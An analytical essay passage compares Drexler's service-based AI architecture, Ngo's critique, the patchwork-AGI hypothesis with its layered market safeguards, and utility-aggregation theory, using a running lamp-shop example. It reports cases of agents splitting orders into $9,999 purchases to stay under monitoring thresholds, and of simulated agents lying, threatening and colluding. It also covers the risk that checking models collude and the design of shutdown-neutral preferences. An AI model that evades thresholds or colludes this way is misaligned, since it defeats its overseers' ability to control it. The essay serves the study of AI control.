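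Drexler grants that something like the convergent subgoals will still appear across the system as a whole. Self-driving cars avoid crashes. Useful software stays in use, and competition keeps improving the hardware it runs on. AI systems bring in resources by providing something valuable, or by theft and fraud. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a word biologists use for a plant's growth toward light. The world economy already has all of them, and he thinks attributing a will to a diffuse system of services would be as misleading as attributing one to the economy.

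The comparison to an economy is fair, but it offers little reassurance about human control. When a tendency comes from thousands of separate incentives, people can't stop it by correcting one goal or switching off one system.

### An agency in place of an agent

For large projects, Drexler has a more specific design, modeled on institutions, which he has called an "open agency" and a "structured agency architecture". His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published around the turn of 2026, observes that spacecraft reach the Moon even though no one person understands everything about a space project and no unified agent controls it.

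Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants to spend at most $200,000 to open a workshop that makes desk lamps. The owner gives the goal, the budget and a rough sketch to several AI models, and they produce competing plans. One is to rent a unit and hire two assemblers, another is to contract the work out, and another is to buy a small automated line. The owner will throw most of them away.

Other models check the plans for faults. One check shows that the automated line needs more power than the building can supply, and another shows that nobody has budgeted for safety certification. The owner uses AI advice to compare the remaining plans and chooses the rented unit. The owner could also reject them all and ask for more.

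Separate systems then do the work. One has three weeks to negotiate a lease below a set rent. Another has $60,000 to spend on equipment and no power to sign the lease. Drexler would limit their authority and resources but not their intelligence, since a cleverer negotiator should get a better lease. Monitoring systems, which do none of the work themselves, compare progress and spending with the plan and report to the owner. If the landlord pulls out in the second week, the planning models draw up new alternatives and the owner chooses again.

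Drexler thinks this arrangement makes AI much easier to correct. An agent may resist changes to its goal, whereas a planning model takes its goal from each new request, and everyone involved expects the plan to change. The plans are also visible, because the planners have to write them down for other systems to carry out.

That only partly answers Yudkowsky, since a laboratory could follow written instructions for the DNA sequence in his example without understanding the result. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. This works if the owner can tell a sound explanation from one that is merely convincing.

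Gwern's argument about delay applies here too, because the owner's choice takes up a larger share of the time as the rest of the work gets faster. Drexler replied in 2019 that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as steering a car, and that strategy depends more on quality. A system able to make an excellent strategic decision could also just suggest it, and he expected senior people to keep their authority. The redundant chief executive in Ngo's example would surely want to keep it, but the shareholders might not agree.

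The design specifies roles but not what fills them. Drexler says that large models of any ability could fill any or all of them. So the planner, the critic and the monitor might be copies of one general model, and "narrow" would describe only their assignments. Much then depends on whether the copies check one another honestly. Drexler would use varied models with opposing jobs, which he thinks would make collusion fragile.

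### After language models

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He reviewed the report in 2023, when GPT-4 was available, and concluded that his general picture still fitted. But he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, and was surprised that a single technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He decided that generality helps specialization, because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow job with some extra training or a prompt. He later wrote in *AI Prospects*, his series of online essays, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

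He conceded more on the difficulty of building a general agent. Language models combine a wide range of abilities in one system, which considerably weakened his claim that combining them would be needlessly complex. General agents seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He also saw that a model with no goals of its own could readily play the part of an agent with goals, including one planning world conquest.

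Ngo reported that many researchers expected to reach superhuman AI by training agents in simulated worlds. He doubted that these agents would be bounded, even if people used them as services. Language models were more encouraging because they instead learned a great deal about the world from text, with little or no practice at acting in it.

By November 2025 Drexler was relying less on engineering costs and more on an argument about selection. Evolution keeps organisms that survive and reproduce, so animals put self-preservation first. Developers keep useful designs and parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, and nobody selects a system for its own survival. Drexler says this produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when given a task or a role. He compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, so his main worry is that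 AI will become very good at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgment and independence, as social media already does by maximizing engagement.

The essay's original title, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, overstated its argument. Drexler soon acknowledged that the title left out important qualifiers, and in January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, he says that AI systems can and do show goal-directed behaviour and that the instrumental convergence arguments are correct when their conditions hold.

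Even the original discussed what Drexler calls contingent agency, which is goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that results from particular choices rather than from intelligence itself. The possible causes he lists include reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of people, designs that maintain a goal over time, and the pursuit of profit. He is reassured that developers could choose otherwise. But developers make commercial agents in much the same way as he describes. They start with a model of human writing, add reinforcement learning, give the result a memory and a long assignment, and sell it. The conditions he lists as possible causes of agency are therefore now common.

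The revised essay also argues that anyone who believes capable AI must become a dangerous agent has to show this for all sufficiently capable AI, while Drexler has to show only that some designs avoid it. This is a sound reply to anyone who calls the danger inevitable. But Ngo and Gwern argue mainly from what competition will lead people to build, so answering them requires showing that a safe design is not only possible but also attractive to build.

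In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes intelligence as a resource and devotes much of the essay to what people might do with it. He thinks events have supported his view, since developers now build systems from many components and orchestration has become central to their work. In the newsletter *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) says Drexler moves the discussion of AI from singular systems to an ecology.

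Drexler still concludes that general ability doesn't require a unified agent, but his argument has changed since 2019. He argued then that such an agent would be harder to build than services and hardly worth having. He still thinks it isn't worth having, but he can no longer count on it being hard to build, so more now depends on people choosing services instead.

### Description, advice and warnings

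Drexler offers CAIS both as a description of how AI develops and as advice to developers. He says that AI advances through increasingly automated research, that the products provide services, and that this can continue until the services cover every task at a superhuman level. He advises developers to stay with that pattern by keeping development separate from the products, giving systems bounded jobs and using some systems to criticize others. He considers it fortunate that this advice matches what developers already do, because they are more likely to adopt safety measures that don't slow them down.

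The match also makes it easy to mistake evidence that Drexler's description is accurate for evidence that people are following his advice. The model-run lamp shop is a set of services under a coordinating model, much as he predicted. If its owner removes the deadline and the budget, the services and the model stay the same, but the owner is no longer following his advice.

Drexler did not claim that services would be inherently safe. A pool that can supply any service can also be used to build a dangerous agent. He expected AGI to appear unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many people want it. The same pool could give criminals new abilities and help companies sell products that harm the people who enjoy them, such as more addictive games.

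Drexler also warns that services that work closely together might develop agent-like behaviour that their designers never intended. He sees no bright line between agents and non-agents, between systems that calculate how to reach a goal and systems that blind selection has shaped to react as if they did, or between safe services and unsafe AGI. Designers therefore can't show that a composite system is harmless just by showing that each part is a tool. He wants them to study such systems using the theory of agents as well as ordinary engineering, and he leaves open which conditions would prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

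Much of Drexler's reassurance depends on timing. He expected highly capable services to arrive before highly capable general agents, so people could use the services to strengthen security, watch for dangerous systems and work out how to control them. His 2023 concession weakens this point, because if general agents are easier to build than he had thought, people will have less time to do this before such agents arrive, and perhaps none.

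### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo was sympathetic to part of the description. He thought AI services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs long before a single system could do all of those jobs. For example, software trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. He doubted that the description would hold for the more powerful AI that came later.

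*Comments on CAIS* sums up his objection as a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Weak services are hard to combine because many jobs don't divide neatly into separate tasks. Ngo gave the example of the post he was writing. He had formed an impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he kept revising that impression as he wrote and needed it in mind for most of the work. He couldn't see how one service would hold it and pass it to another that wrote essays. The lamp shop has the same problem on a small scale. The school's one-off purchase of forty lamps matters for the forecast, the price, the stock order and the advertising, and in the owner-run shop the owner remembers it.

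Engineers could let training divide a system into parts, and Ngo noted that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts people had designed. But then nobody may know what each part does, and CAIS depends on each service having a known task. Without that requirement, he wrote, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

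Ngo also expected services to merge because they would need many of the same abilities. If a hundred services all have to understand contracts, it is probably cheaper to build one system that does, and cheaper still if that system can take on new jobs without retraining. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of AGI that people were already worried about.

Even if the services stay separate, something has to combine them for unfamiliar jobs. Ngo calls this the overseer, and it would need a broad understanding of the world. An overseer with a goal of its own could use the other services to pursue that goal, even if each service was harmless alone. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would still disagree about whether the divided version could compete.

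Ngo thought, with less confidence, that safety researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first. He agreed that services were much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but he expected unified agents to eventually overtake them, and he thought a large risk offered more room for improvement. For illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes four and a half. The result would differ if services were much easier to make safe. Ngo still valued CAIS as a research agenda because it makes people specify what they want AGI to do.

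Language models have since made services easier to combine. Services can now exchange context in ordinary language, so the owner can mention the school's forty lamps in one sentence that every component reads. But a service that runs on a general model is itself powerful, so developers who use one face the other half of Ngo's dilemma. Drexler would let each service be as intelligent as possible while restricting what it may spend, change and decide. Those restrictions would have to hold even if the system is better at finding gaps in them than the people who wrote them.

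## The case that a network can itself become the general intelligence

Somebody must design the whole system to impose Drexler's restrictions on services, but Tomašev and colleagues worry about a system that nobody designs as a whole. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis, published in December 2025, is that general intelligence may first appear across a network of agents, possibly with many different owners, even though no single agent can do everything a person can.

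The argument starts from how uneven AI was at the time. A model could reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Since different agents have different gaps, a network of them might cover a range of abilities that no single member has.

### How the skills add up

Agents differ partly because their builders give them different tools and scaffolds. A scaffold written for legal work might take a model through the steps a lawyer would follow, which helps with contracts but may make the agent worse at everything else. Cost also encourages specialization. Using one of the most capable models to read invoices is expensive, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Each task can then go to the agent that does it best, or to the cheapest one that does it adequately.

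Suppose the financial report in the paper's example is about a lamp manufacturer. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search the web for market news and the manufacturer's filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, finds revenue of $40 million, $46 million and $52.9 million in three years of filings. Agent D, which can run code, calculates that revenue grew by 15% each year and compares this with the market news. Agent A then writes the report. D could not have found the figures it analysed, and A had none of the others' tools.

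This is a good example of combining access but a weak one of combining intelligence, because a single agent with all three tools could presumably write the same report. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested combined intelligence more directly. They gave each agent one of four tools for answering questions about company filings and had the agents bid to take the next step. The highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, so an agent earned money by leaving the problem in a state that others would pay to continue from. The system deleted bankrupt agents and made modified copies of rich ones.

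The market's accuracy rose from 45% to 60% after 30 training tasks. A single agent with all four tools scored 45%, and a rival method whose agents had all the tools and also learned from experience scored 50%. The market had no orchestrator, but all its agents ran on the same underlying model and differed only in their prompts and tools. The gain therefore came from dividing up one model's work rather than from combining different models.

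Agents also need a way to find one another. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools and data, save engineers from writing new code for every connection. Suppose the lamp shop gets ten orders a month from Canada. If an engineer needs a week to connect a customs agent, the owner will fill in the forms by hand. But if the shop's model can find a customs agent in a directory and pay it a few cents per form, the shop gains a new ability without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

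They expect the network's growth to depend on how quickly companies adopt agents. Electricity and computers took a long time to spread because companies had to reorganize around them, and agents may spread slowly for the same reason. The network will stay sparse while connecting agents is expensive, but if connections become nearly free, it could grow faster than people can build safeguards.

### Why nobody might notice

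A company that trains one powerful model knows when the training ends and can test the model before releasing it, but a network may never have such a moment. The lamp shop's customs agent might hire a translation agent that the shop's owner has never heard of, and the translation agent's owner might know nothing about lamps. Each owner sees a product that works as advertised and has no reason to ask what the whole network can do.

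Skills could accumulate slowly in this way, but Tomašev and colleagues also describe a sudden version, in which someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing tasks and choosing agents, and abilities already scattered across the network become usable together.

Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Wealth of Agents*. They simulated 54 specialist developers, each of which built one agent, and tested the agents on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that combine skills such as web search and reading files. No agent scored above 35% alone. Together they scored 61% when the system chose among them using their developers' descriptions, which were often too flattering. The score rose to 70% once the system had learned from experience which agents were good at what. The agents themselves stayed the same, so the nine-point gain came entirely from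 better routing, and it is real but far from a leap to general intelligence.

A network might still need people for their legal standing, established trust or physical bodies. Someone could sign a customs declaration or inspect a warehouse without knowing what the work was for. Tomašev and colleagues think that a network that relies on people can still be a patchwork AGI as long as the agents direct the work, but that this reliance makes containment harder, because switching off the software may not stop people who already have their instructions.

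The paper proposes watching for three signs: a rise in the difficulty of the tasks that agents complete collectively, new collaborations, and stable clusters in the interaction graph, a map in which each agent is a point and each exchange between two agents is a line. The most concerning development, according to the paper, would be a sudden jump in the network's problem-solving ability while it was also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

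Ordinary business could easily produce some of these signs. A shop, its shipping company and its bank form a stable cluster, and every new product line brings new collaborations. So the first sign is probably the strongest evidence, but using it requires knowing how hard the network's tasks are, which the owners of its parts may keep private. The network is also hard to map, because agents can copy themselves, work through proxies or disappear.

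A network's size is also a poor guide to whether it is a general intelligence. More than a million agents registered within days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But elsiejang1 argues in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* that it is not a patchwork AGI, because most of its agents are copies of one Claude model in the same scaffold and so have few complementary skills to combine.

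### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in controlled markets, with monitored channels to the outside world. They describe four layers of protection and expect the combination to be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

The first layer is the design of the market. For example, agents might share a database that becomes less useful when one of them fills it with repetitive summaries. The market could charge more for entries that closely resemble existing ones, so an agent would pay a high fee to submit text that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add new, verifiable facts. The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes useful. An agent could presumably also reword old material until it looked new.

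The second layer sets minimum safety standards for each agent, including a reliable way to interrupt it. Stopping one agent is not enough if it has already passed the work to others. The market therefore has to track every delegated task so that an overseer can stop them all.

Monitoring is the third layer. If agents know the threshold that triggers an investigation, they may learn to stay just below it, as the hypothetical inventory agent did by placing $9,999 orders. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do.

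The last layer is regulation from outside the market. Regulators could require an agent to have insurance before it trades, with a premium based on the risks of its role. Insurers would then have a financial reason to demand good controls, although they would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

The plan needs a central authority to register identities, monitor traffic and halt the market. The authors recognize that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture that authority and turn off the protections. They also expect that requiring human approval for important actions will become impractical if agents make too many requests or learn to manipulate the people who review them.

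### What the markets would reward

A market can give its members incentives that its designers did not intend. For example, Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, which works only if buyers will pay the difference.

Competition can also make agents dishonest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied simulations in which typically four agents ran rival vending businesses for a simulated year. The researchers told the agents to be profitable and did not mention deception or collusion. Of the 2,583 emails the agents exchanged, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and most were plain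 falsehoods. An agent that had just received such an email had 1.65 times the odds of replying in kind, but this is a correlation, and both agents may have been reacting to the same pressure.

*Agent Bazaar*, by Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), shows that giving customers more price information, which most regulators would welcome, can make a market less stable. Five AI-run firms sold the same product for a simulated year. When each customer compared three firms' prices, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, mostly after undercutting one another until they were selling below cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. When customers could compare all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed with every model tested, even when all five had instructions to keep their prices above cost.

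In a second simulation, Karten and colleagues had one dishonest seller run several identities. Whenever an identity's reputation fell too low, the seller replaced it with a new one that started with a good score. A reputation system is of little use against this unless it can link the identities. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent to have an unforgeable identity tied to its legal owner, which addresses this fraud directly. They would also require each agent to put down a deposit that it loses if it behaves maliciously. That depends on someone being able to tell malice or negligence from bad luck, a job they would give to an independent AI overseer.

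*The Wealth of Agents* raises an incentive problem for the hypothesis. In its mathematical model, each developer divides a fixed budget among several skills, and a router picks agents with a probability proportional to their ability. If the router assigns each part of a task separately and developers earn according to what their agents contribute, they can all specialize and none would gain by switching. If they earn according to how much traffic their agents attract, the only stable outcome is for everyone to build a generalist. A market that paid by traffic would therefore drive out the specialists that a patchwork needs. The model is highly simplified, but paying by traffic is an obvious choice for a marketplace because traffic is much easier to measure than contribution.

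### The difference from Drexler

Drexler, like Tomašev and colleagues, thinks a system can have general ability that its parts lack. He finds this mostly reassuring, and treats agent-like behaviour among linked services as a hazard that good design should manage.

Tomašev and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same division of labour. If no single system does everything, no developer is responsible for testing the whole. The network they describe consists of whatever agents people have connected, so it can also grow without the planners, critics and monitors that Drexler would put around a large project. A new combination of agents may be able to cause harm that no member could cause alone, and safety tests on the individual agents would not reveal this.

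They share some of his optimism about control and think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI. A single model does much of its reasoning internally, where people can't easily inspect it, while agents in a network have to send messages and make payments that an overseer can record. This is a fair point about narrow agents, but it becomes weaker as the agents get more capable, because each one then does more of its reasoning internally.

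### How the hypothesis could fail

The authors claim only that AGI may first emerge in a network, which almost nothing could refute. A stronger claim would be that a network of agents will do nearly all human cognitive work before any single agent can. This would be false if one model, given ordinary tools, could do that work first. To confirm it, researchers would need a general network whose members each remained narrow even when given all the tools. Otherwise, the members might seem narrow only because their builders had withheld tools from them.

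Whether a network counts as a general intelligence also depends on the definition. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) proposes that millions of separate, narrow expert modules would count, since human intelligence may be mostly narrow expertise too. By that standard, a network could qualify just by accumulating skills, even if it couldn't cope with new kinds of work.

Neither *Economy of Minds* nor *The Wealth of Agents* confirms the stronger version of the hypothesis, because the specialists in both ran on general models with restricted roles or tools. Hanjie and colleagues also tried their task-splitting method on agents that were already generalists, and it was less accurate and cost more than giving the whole task to one well-chosen agent. The method also did worse on SealQA, a set of questions that mainly require web search. Combining agents helped when they had different strengths and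 the task needed several of those strengths.

Those differences may be smaller than the hypothesis requires. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compared a general model with specialist models built from the same base, and the general one typically did better in every domain, including the specialists' own. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay criticizing the economic view of AI held by Séb Krier, a co-author of the patchwork paper, argues that this pattern is normal. It says that the leading models are the best at almost everything, and that when a specialized system does beat them, the next general model soon absorbs the advance. It also argues that humans trade because they can't merge their minds, and questions why AIs would stay separate enough to need trade. *Position* (2026), however, argues for systems of agents as a path to AGI and points out that no single model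 leads on every benchmark. But a model, like a person, can be general without being the best at everything.

### If the agents become general first

Progress in 2026 has favoured the single model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to the press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he did not formally declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI and called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His remark doesn't settle the matter, but the gap that a patchwork of models was supposed to fill has narrowed considerably since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. The best models now often finish a day's work.

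General agents might still form networks. Some people who replied to the essay on brain hemispheres argued that even a model that can learn any job needs the private documents and history of the company it works for, and cannot hold every company's at once. Its copies would then start with the same abilities but specialize in what they know. The author answered that most jobs need little such knowledge and that one system could switch between many of them. Whether AI works as one system or many may depend on how much private knowledge jobs require.

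*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, considers groups of agents that are already general before they join together. It notes that agents in today's groups often differ only superficially, because they are the same general model given different prompts, and that much of the gain from using a group comes from working in parallel. Future general agents might trade in markets, or they might be copies of a single model under central direction. Human organizations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many others, but an AI chief executive might in some sense talk to every employee.

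The strict patchwork hypothesis would be wrong in that world, since the members would already be general. Tomašev and colleagues say their safeguards would still be useful, because general agents that interact also need governing. But some would fit badly. Market rules apply to separate parties that trade, and a company running ten thousand copies of its own model has no need to send their messages through a market. The copies would also have the same flaws, so the layers of protection would be more likely to fail together, especially if the overseer was another copy.

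## Whether a system of bounded parts must act as one agent

Drexler observed in 2019 that people discussing AI safety widely assumed a set of rational AI systems would behave like a single agent. If that assumption is right, an owner gains little by dividing work among bounded services, because the services will pursue one set of objectives anyway. Much of the assumption's authority comes from the economic theorem that Omohundro relied on, whose best-known version John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

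### The theorem and Drexler's replies

The theorem sets four conditions on an agent that chooses among gambles. The agent can compare any two gambles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Its preference between two gambles stays the same when an equal share of a third gamble is mixed into both. And if it prefers A to B and B to C, it values some mixture of A and C as much as B.

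An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest expected utility. Suppose that for the lamp shop's model a good Christmas has a utility of 10, an ordinary one 6 and a bad one 0. A 70% chance of a good Christmas and a 30% chance of a bad one has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the model chooses it over a guaranteed ordinary Christmas.

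Drexler accepts the theorem but calls the case for a single agent "extraordinarily weak". A program that never acts meets the theorem's conditions, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. A program that acts only once also meets them, however intelligent it is, because it has no other action to contradict.

Rational parts also needn't add up to a rational whole. Drexler points out that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of different agents, and that agents who each choose sensibly can all end up worse off than they could have been. He regards some of this conflict as useful. An owner wants a critic to attack a planner's proposals, and the critic does this better if it doesn't share the planner's aim.

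Drexler's remaining reply is that an outsider can deal with the parts separately. In the owner-run shop, the owner can check a suggested price with a rival pricing tool. Treating the tools as one entity assumes that the owner can't do this. The reply is much weaker for the model-run shop, where the owner deals mainly with the model and the model uses the tools.

So a collection of rational services need not be a single agent. But turning it into one may not take much, and Drexler himself notes that evolution made powerful agents out of simpler cognitive systems.

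### A vote and a set of weights

Suppose the lamp shop has to choose one of three plans for November. The pricing, ordering and advertising tools each score the plans from 1 to 3, with 3 the best.

| Plan | Pricing | Ordering | Advertising | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: discount the desk lamps | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| y: launch a floor lamp | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| z: sell lamps in pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |

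In the scripted shop, a program compares the plans two at a time and chooses the one that most tools rank higher. Pricing and advertising rank x above y, pricing and ordering rank y above z, and ordering and advertising rank z above x. Each tool's ranking is consistent, but the majority's ranking is circular. No utility function can represent it, because the function would have to give x a higher number than y, y a higher number than z, and z a higher number than x. If every change of plan costs $10 in new web pages, the script can move from x to z, from z to y and from y back to x, and the shop will have lost $30 to return to its original plan.

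The programmer could stop the circling by allowing only two votes, but then their order would decide the result, and a programmer who gave no thought to the order would have chosen the November plan by accident. If the first vote is between x and y, x wins and then loses to z. If the first vote is between y and z, y wins and then loses to x.

A coordinator could combine the tools' scores by multiplying them by 0.5 for pricing, 0.3 for ordering and 0.2 for advertising, then adding the results. Plan x gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2, y gets 2.1 and z gets 1.7. The group now has a consistent ranking and maximizes one function, although none of the tools has changed. With equal weights all three plans would tie, so the preference for x comes entirely from the coordinator's weights. If the owner moves 0.1 of the weight from pricing to ordering, the totals become 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and the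 shop launches plan y, the floor lamp, instead.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a rational group has to work something like this. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, explain, the theorem assumes that each member meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and that the group does too. It also assumes that whenever every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

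u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

None of the weights θ is negative, and the constant γ does not affect any choice. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that a group's utility function stays close to a weighted sum even if it only nearly respects its members' unanimous judgments. The distance is at most half the amount by which the group may depart from the usual unanimity conditions.

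Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group already has consistent preferences and works out what form they must take. It doesn't prove that rational services merge into one agent, and it doesn't apply to the voting script, which never satisfies that assumption.

The members also have to agree about the facts. Danan and colleagues report that when each member judges the probabilities for itself, this kind of aggregation is impossible unless all members hold the same beliefs. If the ordering tool predicts a busy December and the pricing tool predicts a quiet one, there may be no consistent way to combine their judgments while preserving everything they agree on. An orchestrator that gives every tool the same forecast removes this obstacle, so an ordinary improvement in communication also makes it easier for the shop to act as one agent.

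Danan and colleagues also show that a group can lack a complete ranking even if every member has one. Suppose the owner keeps advertising's weight at 0.2, can narrow pricing's weight only to between 0.4 and 0.5, and gives ordering the rest. Plans x and y then beat z whatever the exact weights are, but whether x beats y depends on them. A group that acts only when every permitted weighting agrees therefore leaves x and y unranked.

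### Vetoes and the reasons to trade them

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes systems that neither maximize a utility function nor waste money going in circles, though Omohundro's traveller suggests that a system must do one or the other. A two-person committee ordering a pizza can behave this way. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must approve any change. They will exchange plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni.

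This committee's preferences between the two toppings are incomplete, so no ordinary utility function describes them. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent committee would swap freely in both directions. Still, nobody can get the committee to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began, because each trade has to leave both members at least as well off. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, although it may need many members.

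If each of the lamp shop's three tools had a veto, the November cycle would disappear. Whichever plan the shop started with, one tool would score it 3 and block any change, so the shop would keep that plan.

Wentworth's larger example is a financial market, which is hard to exploit but generally has no utility function of its own. Past trading changes the distribution of wealth among traders, so a market can return to the same prices and then respond differently to the same offer. This distribution works as a hidden memory, and a network of trading agents, such as Tomašev and colleagues describe, would have one too.

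Vetoes can also make a group miss opportunities. Suppose the pricing and advertising tools both score the shop's current range at 2. A supplier will soon offer either plain, cheap lamps, which pricing scores at 5 and advertising at 1, or designer lamps, which pricing scores at 1 and advertising at 5. The offers are equally likely. If the tools keep their vetoes, one of them will block whichever offer comes, and both will stay at 2. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each has an expected score of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so both gain by giving up their vetoes. After enough agreements like this, they would accept any change that raised their combined score, and from outside they would look like a single agent with Harsanyi's weighted sum as its goal.

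Wentworth came to think along these lines, arguing with David Lorell that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies, meaning that they choose one course when another would have been better by their own standards. Petersen (2023) disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent can avoid the problem by comparing whole plans instead of single steps, and by never continuing with a plan that is clearly worse than one it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following a precise version of this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

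In the supplier example, the rule excludes only the plan of refusing both offers. A plan to accept only the plain lamps has an expected score of 3.5 for pricing and 1.5 for advertising. Compared with 3 each, this is better for pricing but worse for advertising, so the agent may still choose it. The agent's preferences remain incomplete even though it no longer wastes opportunities. Petersen also derives limits on how far repeated choices can push such an agent towards acting as if its preferences were complete.

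The dispute bears on a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to build AI with a deliberate gap in its preferences, so that it prefers neither a longer life nor a shorter one. Such an AI would have no reason to give anything up to prevent its shutdown. The proposal would fail if acting sensibly always led the AI to fill that gap.

Petersen shows that a single agent with gaps in its preferences can keep them. The trading argument is more worrying for separate agents that can bargain. To make the supplier deal, the tools would have to foresee the offers, care about results after their own job was done, and rely on each other to keep the agreement. The shop's pricing tool does none of these things, but an AI negotiator with a quarterly budget and a memory of past deals might do all three. Bargaining is therefore most likely to unify parts that are already agents, and it gives little reason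 to expect a set of simple tools to become one agent.

### What the system does when a part is missing

Consistent preferences are a poor sign of danger. The coordinator with three weights is consistent, yet it only ranks the plans it is given. The imagined retailer with conflicting inventory and cash agents was inconsistent, but it still split its orders into $9,999 purchases to get around the finance chief. Goal-directed behaviour like this can get around people's controls whether or not a utility function describes the whole company.

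A group can also reach conclusions that most of its members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how groups such as companies can count as agents, and Tomašev and colleagues cite them for the idea that a group agent may have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. Suppose the lamp shop will order more stock only if demand is rising and the supplier is reliable. The pricing tool rates both conditions as true, the ordering tool only the first, and the advertising tool only the second. If the shop takes a majority vote on each condition and orders when both pass, it will order stock even though two of its three tools would recommend against it. An auditor who examined the tools but not the voting procedure wouldn't predict this.

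A better test is whether the whole system finds another way to the same result when a part fails or one approach is blocked. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this idea a formal basis. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will change its prices. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider. An observer who looked only at what the rock did might still conclude that it was optimizing the flow of water.

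In their example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. That change identifies the mouse's move as a decision and the cheese as its objective. Kenton and colleagues provide algorithms that use experiments like this to find the decisions and objectives in a causal model.

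Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the experimenter draws its boundary, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, by Kenton and colleagues' definition, most systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents when considered together with their training process, but usually not on their own once training has stopped.

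A frozen language model in a scaffold is harder to classify. Its parameters don't change, but it can read an error message and try something else within the same task. That makes a shop run by the model more adaptable than one run by a frozen controller that always gives the same response to the same readings.

An owner could test the lamp shop by closing its account with the usual supplier. The scripted shop will probably fail until its programmer intervenes, so only the script and the programmer together pass the test. The model-run shop may find another supplier without help. Next, the owner could switch off the advertising tool and see whether the model writes the copy itself, or switch off the model and see whether anything else takes over. If sales recover after the loss of any one tool but stop after the loss of the model, the goal-directed part is easy to find. If sales recover after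 every removal, including the model's, nobody can stop the system by switching off one component.

The test has to include changes the programmer didn't foresee, because a script with a backup supplier in its code also recovers from the first failure. The system must also be able to notice these changes, since even a capable agent can't adapt to something it doesn't know about. Kenton and colleagues make the same allowance for the mouse.

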